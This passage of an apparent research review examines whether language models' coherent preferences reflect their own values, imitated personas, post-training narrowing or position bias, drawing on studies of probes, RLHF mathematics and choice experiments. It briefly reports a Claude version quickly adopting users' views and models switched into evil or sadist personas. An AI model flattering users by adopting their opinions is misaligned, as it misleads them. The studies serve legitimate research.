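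A correlation of 0.98 requires very little noise in either set of utilities. So the network could produce at least two stable and quite different sets of preferences, and a single sentence switched between them. If a good fit to a utility function showed that a network had values of its own, this network would have Sanders's values and Trump's at the same time. It makes more sense to attribute each ranking to the character.

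The default ranking still matters, because most users talk to the default character. The network may also have preferences beneath the characters, just as a human actor can answer convincingly as Trump and still have political opinions of their own.

In an online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, one critic suggested that a model's default answers might also be a kind of portrayal. Without other information, a model may predict what the median person in its training data would prefer, after some adjustment by post-training. The critic added that one version of Claude was notorious for quickly adopting whatever views it thought the user held. Mazeika replied that changing the persona does change the values, as expected, but that the default persona's values are quite stable and barely changed even when the researchers put the questions in the middle of long software-engineering logs. Mazeika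 agreed that models might adjust their values during a conversation, and wondered whether a model that flatters its user would acquire new values that were also coherent.

The stability that Mazeika described is compatible with the critic's suggestion that the model predicts one typical person's answers. Such a model should keep giving the same answers until the text indicates that a different person is speaking, and a log of code changes doesn't indicate that. A long conversation with someone who has strong opinions would be a harder test of stability.

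Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate a large model's utilities from its internal activity, which they take as direct evidence that the model represents those utilities. But a model that plays a character well has to represent what that character wants, so it would pass this test too. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, examined what such a representation tracks. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted utilities to its choices. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the model's internal activity.

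They trained the probe only on the default Assistant's choices, then tested it while the model played other characters. One was an evil character whose utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. The probe's estimates correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's utilities, but this correlation should have been negative if the probe were only detecting what the Assistant likes. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, and this order reversed when the model played the evil character.

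When Gilg and colleagues amplified the signal on one task and reduced it on the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 95% on average across six characters. The opposite change lowered it to about 5%. The network seems to use some of the same machinery to represent the current character's preferences, whichever character that is. The researchers also looked for a set of preferences common to all the characters, as we might expect if a single agent were playing them, and found no clear sign of one.

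These results come mainly from one model and from characters created by prompts. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the same intervention had no comparable effect on choices. When the researchers fine-tuned that model to be a sadist, a probe trained on the Assistant could predict essentially nothing about the sadist's preferences, and vice versa. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate.

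### Do sports loyalties bring politics with them?

If training selects a character, teaching a model one of that character's opinions should bring out others that usually go with it. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this by training two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model. One was trained on 99 examples naming a team from the American South as its favorite, and the other on 98 naming a team from a coastal state. Terry expected the Southern version to become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal.

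Terry then asked both versions, along with the original model, nine political questions chosen in advance, each with an answer from 0 to 9. The original model put at least 95% of the probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The answers of both trained versions were more spread out and sometimes centered several points away from the original's. But the two versions mostly changed in the same way, and the changes didn't clearly lean left or right. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion rights, usually a liberal one.

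This is evidence, though fairly weak, against a simple form of persona selection, in which a model trained to answer like a Southern football fan also adopts Southern politics. Plenty of people who support Southern teams are liberals, so each example provides little information about the speaker's politics. The training data also named about a hundred different favorite teams in answer to the same question, which no single fan would do, so the model may have learned to answer like many different fans instead of one.

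Terry offers two other explanations. The original model tends to say it has no personal opinions, so both trained versions may mainly have learned to express opinions. That would explain why the two versions changed alike, and it would fit persona selection, since an opinionated character replaced a neutral one in both cases. Alternatively, the training may have damaged the model. When Terry asked the trained versions to explain their more extreme ratings, they sometimes contradicted the rating, said they had meant another number, or produced nonsense such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training a third version on favorite colors would help show whether the sports teams mattered.

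About a hundred short examples on an unrelated subject were enough to make almost certain political answers less certain. The original model's certainty therefore seems to have depended on its later training as well as on the text it first learned from.

### Where imitation should show

If models get their coherent preferences from imitating human text, a base model should already show much of that coherence before post-training, at least when the prompt makes clear that someone is answering the question. It may be less decisive than the post-trained assistant because it still divides its predictions among many characters. But it should prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact just as reliably.

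Coherence should also be weakest where writers disagree. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between the same pairs of outcomes as the models. If a model imitates many writers at once, its choice probabilities should follow the share of people who prefer each outcome, so it should be less decisive about a carbon tax than about a large sum of money. If it imitates a single character, it could be decisive about both. The disagreement should then appear when the model changes character, so that it prefers the money whether it is playing Sanders or Trump but makes different choices about the tax.

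Finally, both the ranking and its coherence should change with the character. A capable model should score high for coherence when it plays someone with firm, well-documented views, and much lower when it plays someone who decides everything on a whim. The drop should be larger for capable models than for weak ones, because capable models are better at staying in character. If the Assistant's usual ranking persisted even when the model otherwise played the part well, imitation would not be the whole explanation.

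## The case that post-training narrows the answers

Imitating human text explains a model's ranking better than its confidence. Post-training could make up the difference by turning weak preferences into firm ones.

### How training sharpens a choice

Developers who use RLHF also penalize the model for moving away from the model it started as, so that it keeps writing sensible text. For a given question, the training maximizes

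$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward $r(y)$ of the answers $y$ that the trained model $\pi$ gives. In the second term, the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what the best possible solution $\pi^*$ does to the odds between any two answers:

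$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. Suppose a model picks the kayak over ten terabytes of cloud storage 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the reward for picking the kayak is 0.3 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor is $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, or about 20, so the new odds are about 30 to 1. The model now picks the kayak about 97% of the time.

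Under the formula that reward models usually assume, a reward difference of 0.3 means that only 57% of raters prefer one answer to the other. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that training in effect raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that started out evenly split ends up giving that answer 99.9999% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, even a 51-49 split makes the model always give the majority's answer. DPO aims at the same optimum and should sharpen choices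 in the same way.

So far, the raters' preferences have done the sharpening. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a way for a model's own leanings to grow stronger even when raters see no difference in quality. People tend to like text that feels familiar, and a base model gives familiar text a high probability. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters still tended to score the more probable answer as more helpful. If the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ for typical text, then between two answers of equal quality the optimum raises the model's old odds to the power

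$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, both invented values, the power is 6 and a 60% preference becomes 92%. A 50-50 choice stays at 50-50, and no preference reverses. However, Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from full written replies. Raters rarely grade single-letter answers, so the effect on forced choices has to carry over from other kinds of answers.

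### From sharper choices to fewer cycles

Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the higher-ranked outcome in any pair with probability $q$. If we ask about each pair once, the answers can form a cycle in two ways. The model can get A-B and B-C right but A-C wrong, which has probability $q^2(1-q)$. Or it can get only A-C right, which has probability $q(1-q)^2$. Added together, these give

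$$P(\text{cycle}) = q(1-q)$$

Suppose a model ranks three options and, when shown each pair, independently picks the higher-ranked one 60% of the time. Its three choices will form a cycle 24% of the time. If it picks the higher-ranked option 97% of the time, they will form a cycle about 3% of the time. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a model can lose most of its cycles just by becoming more decisive.

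Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair, which averages out much of the noise. If we count the outcome chosen in more of the 20 answers as the winner, the cycle rate falls to about 9% for a model that picks its preferred outcome 60% of the time, and to practically zero for one that picks it 97% of the time. Sharpening still reduces cycles, but it accounts for a smaller drop because repeating the questions already removes many of them.

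Sharpening can also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a small base model picks the higher-ranked outcome 55% of the time and a large one 60%. With one answer per pair, their cycle rates are almost identical, at 25% and 24%. If sharpening raises the odds of both to the sixth power, they pick the higher-ranked outcome 77% and 92% of the time, and their cycle rates fall to 18% and 7%. The same post-training could therefore produce a trend with capability by enlarging small differences between the base models.

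Decisiveness reduces cycles only if the model's choices follow an underlying order. If post-training fixed the model's choice for each pair independently and at random, the model would be completely decisive, but a quarter of all triples would still form cycles. GPT-4o's rate was about 2.5%. The narrowing explanation therefore requires an ordering, either a weak one already in the base model or one introduced by post-training.

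### Variety lost at each stage

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When sampling, the model favored the more likely option but didn't reproduce the proportions, as we would expect from sharpening.

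They also measured the error at each stage of training in OLMo-2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The error is the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the requested distribution. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In another test, they applied part of SFT's change to the base model's weights, then all of it, then 125% of it. The error and the probability of the model's favorite answer both rose steadily.

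Another of their tests comes closer to measuring preferences than telling a model to answer at random does. They had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions as a person described in the prompt, and repeated each combination of person and question 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how the variety of full written answers changed across checkpoints of Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

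| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models lost their variety at different points in training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the Think model's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct model's came from many sources. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed very little variety. Suppressing the Think models' written reasoning did not restore the variety of their final answers, so the narrowing was already in the weights.

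Some of the lost variety was mistakes. A base model that answers a problem in five wrong ways and one right way looks more varied than a model that always gets it right. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Answers can also have similar wording and still disagree. On prompts about contested values, the Think model's answers grew much closer in meaning overall but still often contradicted each other. The Instruct model's answers did so less.

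Narrowing is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers can be more varied than the distribution they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Training on known mixtures of opinion

Released models learn from data whose mixture of opinions nobody has measured. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture. They took Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups of Americans most often gave opposing answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

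For each pair of groups, they reworded half of the questions in 25 ways to make training examples and kept the other half out of training. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before this training, all three models picked the first option on about 95% or more of the questions, so the team could not tell which opinions the models leaned toward.

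Each model went through SFT, either alone or followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with each other. For each question, the model produced eight answers. The researchers then drew one group's answer at random according to the mixture and rewarded only the model's answers that picked the same option. Training made answers with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. When all eight answers are alike, none earns an above-average reward, so the model learns almost nothing.

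When training had several stages, the earlier stages used an even mixture and only the last stage's mixture varied. The researchers checked how often the model's most probable answer matched each group's. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer and the model gave it 85% of the time, the model had amplified the majority by 15 points. The score is the average over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%, and its highest possible value is 25 points. A negative score means the model favored the majority less than its training data did.

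| Training | Amplification, trained questions | Amplification, untrained questions | Confidence after an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 | nearly 0.8 |

The amplification scores are averages over the three models and the three pairs of groups. Confidence runs from 0, when the model gives every option the same probability, to 1, when it gives one option all the probability.

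On trained questions, the models favored the majority more strongly than the data did in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training. On untrained questions, they still leaned toward the majority, but less than the data did. The lean grew as the mixture moved from 30% to 70% and changed little outside that range.

The high score for SFT partly reflects how Liu and colleagues measured it. A model that had learned a 70-30 split perfectly would assign the majority answer a higher probability on every question, so it would appear to side with the majority 100% of the time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification remained but was smaller, and it fell most for SFT. Tests for cycles can exaggerate in the same way if they record only which outcome wins more often.

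The last column is the most relevant to coherence. After SFT on an even mixture, the models had low confidence in their answers, as was appropriate for that data. Adding DPO and then GRPO raised their confidence above 0.9, although the data still favored neither group. Post-training can therefore make a model answer confidently even when its training data contains no majority view. This confidence would not prevent cycles in the model's preferences, because nothing ties its answer on one question to its answer on the next. The survey questions shared no outcomes, so Liu and colleagues could not test whether the answers formed a ranking.

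GRPO's results also show that real training can end far from the ideal optimum. Liu and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so always giving the majority answer would have earned the most reward. But the two training sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the majority least. They suggest that DPO had already made the model so confident that its eight answers were usually alike, which left GRPO little to learn from.

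In another version of the experiment, the models were trained on examples that included written reasoning, and they reasoned before answering. This mostly removed the amplification, so the share of answers siding with each group stayed close to that group's share of the training data. But the models' confidence in their final answers was close to 1 for every mixture of training data. The uncertainty probably moved into the reasoning, with the models arguing for one side on some questions and the other side on others, then giving the answer they had argued for. If so, reasoning can make a model more decisive about each answer without making it side more consistently with one group.

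### Strengthening a lean or installing a ranking

Post-training might strengthen preferences that a base model already has, or it might replace them, and the formula for the optimum allows both. An existing preference reverses when the reward for the less likely answer is higher by more than $\beta$ times the logarithm of the old odds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reversing a 60% preference takes a gap of about 0.04, which raters produce when just 51% of them prefer the less likely answer. Reversing a 95% preference takes only about 57%. If training reached the optimum, the raters' preferences would therefore override most of the model's own.

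Ordinary preference data seems to have much less effect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set most of the positions, often very early. One model became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration after SFT on real chatbot conversations, most of which were neutral. It became more supportive of immigration when trained on a different dataset instead. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style.

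Bhatia and colleagues also made preference data in which the two answers took opposite sides. DPO on this data greatly strengthened a position the model already leaned toward, but moved the model only partway toward a position it didn't already lean toward. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method most associated with RLHF, barely changed the model's positions in either direction. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between SFT and DPO. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture could erase any party preference they had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, but DPO on an even mixture left the model close to the preference it had started with.

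These results suggest that SFT is better at adding new preferences, and that DPO mostly strengthens preferences the model already has. They don't fully explain why post-training would sharpen a choice between, say, kayaks and cloud storage. Ordinary preference data probably contains nothing about that choice, and when two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy leaves their relative odds unchanged. Any sharpening must therefore come from something more general, such as the raters' taste for typical answers or a habit of answering firmly that the model learned during SFT.

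Preferences instilled by training would not automatically be coherent. A reward model scores every reply, so it always ranks the possible replies to a single question. But the reply "A" may mean a kayak in one question and an asteroid impact in another, and the scores across thousands of questions need not imply one consistent ranking of outcomes. They would if the training rewarded something general.

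*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows that post-training can give models a general preference that they then apply to new cases. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas, always favoring the same side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions, including ones about work and family, which the training data didn't cover. They did so even on values where they had initially leaned the other way, so the training did more than sharpen existing preferences.

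Such training also made it harder for the models to take the opposite side when asked. In most failures, they could no longer identify which answer the opposite view called for. But Llama 3.3 70B could still answer as either Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, so its post-training had not erased the alternatives to its default ranking.

Early training can also make a preference hard to change. Liu and colleagues told versions of Llama-3.1-8B to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Versions that had been neutral after both the first and last stages of training switched on 58% of the questions, compared with 2% for versions that had leaned Republican after both. A preference that persists despite such instructions may reflect the order of training rather than any reasoning behind it.

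### Agreement between models

Narrowing would explain why each model keeps giving the same answers, but not by itself why capable models have similar utilities, since each model could narrow to different answers. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its answers. The favorites of five other model families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

Evidence of convergence in open-ended writing is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that this claim rested on comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which will always be less alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter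 baseline, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the larger claim is true.

Developers could pass on a model's preferences by training other models on its output. Liu and colleagues had versions of Llama-3.1-8B with opposite leanings answer exam questions, common-sense puzzles and mathematics problems, none of which asked for opinions. They then used these versions as teachers, training smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on their answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. Models from different companies might therefore agree if they learned from the same few teachers.

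### How narrowing would show up

If models' preferences look coherent because post-training narrows their answers, measured coherence should rise at the stages where variety falls. Most of the rise should come with SFT in Olmo 3 Think, and DPO should add a second rise in Olmo 3 Instruct. The RL-Zero models should remain about as incoherent as the base model, because they kept nearly all of its variety. If their coherence rose as much as the other models' did, narrowing would not explain the rise.

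Post-trained models should also be highly decisive about choices that divide people and choices on which the base model had only a slight preference. If post-training only sharpened the base model's preferences, the order of outcomes would stay the same, and the post-trained model would still be evenly split wherever the base model was. If post-training installed a ranking instead, the order would change, and it would change differently in copies of the same base model trained on different data.

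Finally, most of the gain in coherence should disappear once researchers make the models equally decisive. They can do this by raising the sampling temperature, which divides the log odds between answers by its value. For a one-letter answer, a temperature of 6 exactly reverses raising the odds to the sixth power, so a 92% preference returns to 60%. If post-training only sharpens preferences, a post-trained model adjusted this way should fit a single ranking no better than its base model does. A better fit would mean that post-training had improved the ranking itself or removed errors such as a habit of picking the first option.

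## The case that models have only become better at answering the question

A model can have a consistent ranking of outcomes and still score badly on a coherence test. It may misread the options, reply with something other than a letter, or pick the first option regardless of what it describes. If larger models make these mistakes less often, measured coherence will rise with capability even if the models' underlying rankings are no more coherent. This explanation still assumes that the models have rankings, which better answers reveal more accurately.

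### How poor answering hides a ranking

Suppose a model's view of two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, gives log odds of $d$ in favor of $x$, and habit adds $b$ to the log odds of whichever outcome comes first. In the design that Mazeika and colleagues used, $x$ comes first in half of the questions, so the measured probability of choosing it is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{\sigma(d + b) + \sigma(d - b)}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ converts log odds into a probability. If $d$ is 2 and there is no habit, the model chooses $x$ 88% of the time. With a habit of 2, the measured figure falls to 74%, and with a habit of 4 it falls to 56%. Three models that differed only in this habit would seem to differ in how firmly they preferred $x$.

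The habit weakens the measured preference but doesn't reverse it. Over 20 answers, the model with a habit of 4 favors $x$ about 71% of the time, splits them 10-10 about 28% of the time, and favors $y$ less than 1% of the time. A pure position habit therefore explains low decisiveness better than it explains cycles, at least when researchers average over both orders.

Random misreadings can do both. If the same model misread half of the questions and guessed the answers to those, its 88% preference would come out at 69%, and some pairs would flip by chance. But a stable misunderstanding would not cause cycles. A model that always mistook a kayak for a luxury yacht would rank the kayak too high in every comparison.

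*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which measured how often models prefer text written by a model, shows how a habit of choosing by position can distort a result. With product descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B chose the model-written text about 20 percentage points less often when it had written that text itself than when another model had. But position decided 72% of its choices when the text was its own, compared with 26% when the text was another model's. Among the choices that content decided, it chose the model-written text slightly more often when the text was its own, by only 2 points.

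### Does always picking "A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that even strong models sometimes pick the same letter when the order of the two options is swapped. On pairs where a model's confidence was low, GPT-4o often favored "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". The researchers argue that this is a learned way of expressing indifference, since a model with no preference still has to give an answer.

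Their main evidence is that averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into 50-50, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models. In one example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. GPT-4o's choices clearly depended on what the options were, and the letter determined its choice only when the values were fairly close.

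The better fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging cancels a lean toward one letter and so would improve the fit even if the lean were a meaningless habit. The formula above can also reproduce the car example if GPT-4o slightly prefers the car or the money at $3,000 but the habit outweighs that preference. Raising the sum in small steps would help to show whether GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, because an indifferent model should start to favor the money after a small increase.

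The reply is also hard to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that rising decisiveness is a sign of preferences becoming more complete. Complete preferences can include indifference, so if the weak models' 50-50 results express indifference, they are not a sign of incompleteness. If the weak models had no settled view, or couldn't follow the question, their order effects did not express indifference.

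Even if the reply is right about GPT-4o, it doesn't settle what caused the trend across models. Mazeika and colleagues think larger models become more confident in their preferences, which makes order effects rarer. But the drop in order effects could also explain the higher confidence, because their confidence score rises automatically when a model stops favoring one letter.

### Testing the reply with portfolios

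*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios. Each option gave an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The models had to reply with one letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the probability of every possible reply directly from the seven open models, but mostly estimated it from repeated answers for the five closed ones.

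They scored the models on several conditions from economic theory, three of which bear on this explanation. Completeness is the share of probability that the model puts on the offered letters, which differs from what Mazeika and colleagues meant by the term. To test reflexivity, they offered the same portfolio as both A and B. The score is 1 if the model splits its probability evenly and 0 if it puts everything on one letter. Transitivity is the share of triples in which the third choice agrees with the order implied by the other two.

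| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
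| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 |

Every open model except Gemma 4 leaned toward the first option. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster also asked each question with the portfolios swapped and took half the difference between the two log odds, which cancels the lean and keeps the preference. They corrected the closed models' results in a similar way. The lean was largest in Qwen 3 14B, where it averaged 1.38 in log odds, enough to turn an even choice into an 80-20 one. In Qwen 3 8B, the lean changed direction when the researchers drew the portfolio pairs at random instead of choosing them for statistical efficiency.

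The reflexivity scores give the indifference reply some support. When both portfolios were identical, Qwen 3 14B put more than 99.9% of its probability on one letter, far more than its average 80-20 lean. A constant habit would be equally strong in both cases, so the model seems to do something different when there is nothing to choose between, much as Mazeika and colleagues suggest. Most of the newer and larger models also scored close to zero on reflexivity, so favoring one letter between identical options is not a sign of a weak model.

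A further test on the seven open models measured how often position decided the choice, meaning that the model picked the same letter after the portfolios were swapped. This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14% of those where higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. Even the 8-billion-parameter models understood the options, and position mattered most when they had little reason to prefer either one.

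But a model may still have a preference when position decides its choice. Buchanan and Foster describe the lean toward one letter as latent in the models' scores and visible in their choices only when the options are close. With an 80-20 lean, the letter determines the most likely answer whenever the model's own preference is weaker than 80-20. Treating all those cases as indifference would miss many moderate preferences.

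The lean also depends on details that should not affect how a model expresses indifference. When the researchers reworded the question, Gemma 2's reflexivity score fell from 0.80 to 0.17, while Ministral 3's rose from 0.09 to 0.72 under a different rewording. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, GPT-3.5 picked the first text in 11% of trials in one run of a comparison and 49% in another run the same day.

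### Order effects where indifference makes no sense

Models also favor particular positions when one answer is correct. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85% when they reordered multiple-choice options. They attribute the gaps to models being uncertain between their top choices. A model whose answer changes with the order may therefore be unsure which option is correct, rather than indifferent between them.

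The Korean study also shows that averages can hide these effects. On a test of social bias, using one fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the model's overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of items, the model switched between answering and declining when only the position of the options changed.

The preferred position varies between models. *SCOPE* (2025) found that on questions with four options, ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. A model may be responding to the letter instead of the position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that 43 models leaned toward "A" even when researchers randomized the order of the options. It also reports that neither telling models about the randomization nor asking them to reason step by step removes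 the bias.

A model that picks the same letter when the options are swapped may be indifferent, have a weak preference or be ignorant about the options. Mazeika and colleagues are right that order effects do not show that a model lacks preferences. But less capable models are probably uncertain more often, including about what the options mean, and they would look more decisive if they became less uncertain.

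### Do small models look coherent on easy questions?

If poor answering causes most of the trend, small models should do almost as well as large ones once the options are easy to understand and researchers have corrected for the order in which they appear. The portfolio results broadly fit this prediction. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.994 on transitivity and the 70B version 1.000. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much newer model than either, scored lowest.

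Larger models did not always follow the format better, either. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on replies other than the offered letters, compared with a tenth for the 8B version. Buchanan and Foster note that some models tend to begin with formatting characters such as asterisks, which has little to do with whether they understand the question.

But these scores leave little room for improvement, and choosing between portfolios described by two numbers is much simpler than comparing a carbon tax with a new species. The smallest models had 8 billion parameters, while those in *Utility Engineering* went down to half a billion. The result shows that small models can be highly coherent in an easy setting, but not that they would be equally coherent about everything else.

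The researchers also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have different attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and the other more cautious. Besides instilling these attitudes, the training penalized replies outside the given options and uneven answers when the portfolios were identical. Both copies scored above 0.99 on completeness and about 0.99 on reflexivity. Training can therefore make a model much better at answering the question, whichever preference it instills.

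Asking for an explanation first did not have the same benefit. The lean toward the first option grew in three of the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, and reversed in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lean rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log odds, which means that on an otherwise even choice, the model would pick the first option about 93% of the time, up from about 54%.

### When models have to do the task they choose

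Wang and colleagues' study tests the trend better because it covers a wider range of capability and uses more varied options. Its main question test used 200 questions, 20 in each of ten categories. Nine categories came from Quora and included troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments. The tenth contained questions written to elicit the kind of essay models produce when free to write about anything. Each model made 900 choices between questions from different categories.

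The models made 720 choices among 180 work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers cut off each model's work on the chosen task after 300 tokens, without warning. Having to do the task makes the choice more than hypothetical, but a model can still choose a task by its position and then do it.

Wang and colleagues put the two options in random order and counted cycles from the raw choices, without averaging over both orders, so a habit of choosing by position creates cycles. A model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing between tasks at random, and about a quarter of its triples will be cycles even if it has a perfectly consistent underlying ranking.

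On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by 257 to 1. A position bias that strong would make an underlying 88% preference look like about 51%, even after averaging over both orders. The bias was generally larger for work tasks than for Quora questions, perhaps because the task descriptions are longer. In some models it also changed direction. Mistral Large, for example, favored the second question but the first work task. This pattern looks more like trouble handling long options than a fixed way of expressing indifference.

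Models that reasoned before answering leaned less on average. On an evenly matched pair of work tasks, a typical lean would make them pick the favored position about 64% of the time, compared with 92% for models that did not reason. This differs from the portfolio result, where the researchers asked ordinary models to explain themselves. The reasoning models were also more capable overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

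More capable models tended to have fewer cycles on the Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67), regardless of which capability index was used. With six alternative measures, including release date, the correlation ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 for the Quora questions and from −0.41 to −0.63 for the work tasks. The researchers also excluded models with strong position habits, defined as those that would pick one position at least 76% of the time on an even choice. The Quora correlation held up fairly well, but the rank correlation fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant.

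On the work tasks, the filter cut the correlation to −0.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position habits may have inflated the original trend, though they still prefer the unfiltered results. But the filter removed four of the six least capable models, and with only 13 models left, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.35. The work-task results therefore can't show whether the trend disappears once position is controlled for.

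Position bias alone explains the results for preference strength less well. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias and removed it before measuring the strength of its preferences. Strength still rose with capability on both the work tasks (a correlation of 0.55) and the Quora questions. Better comprehension could explain the remaining rise, because random misreadings also make preferences look weak.

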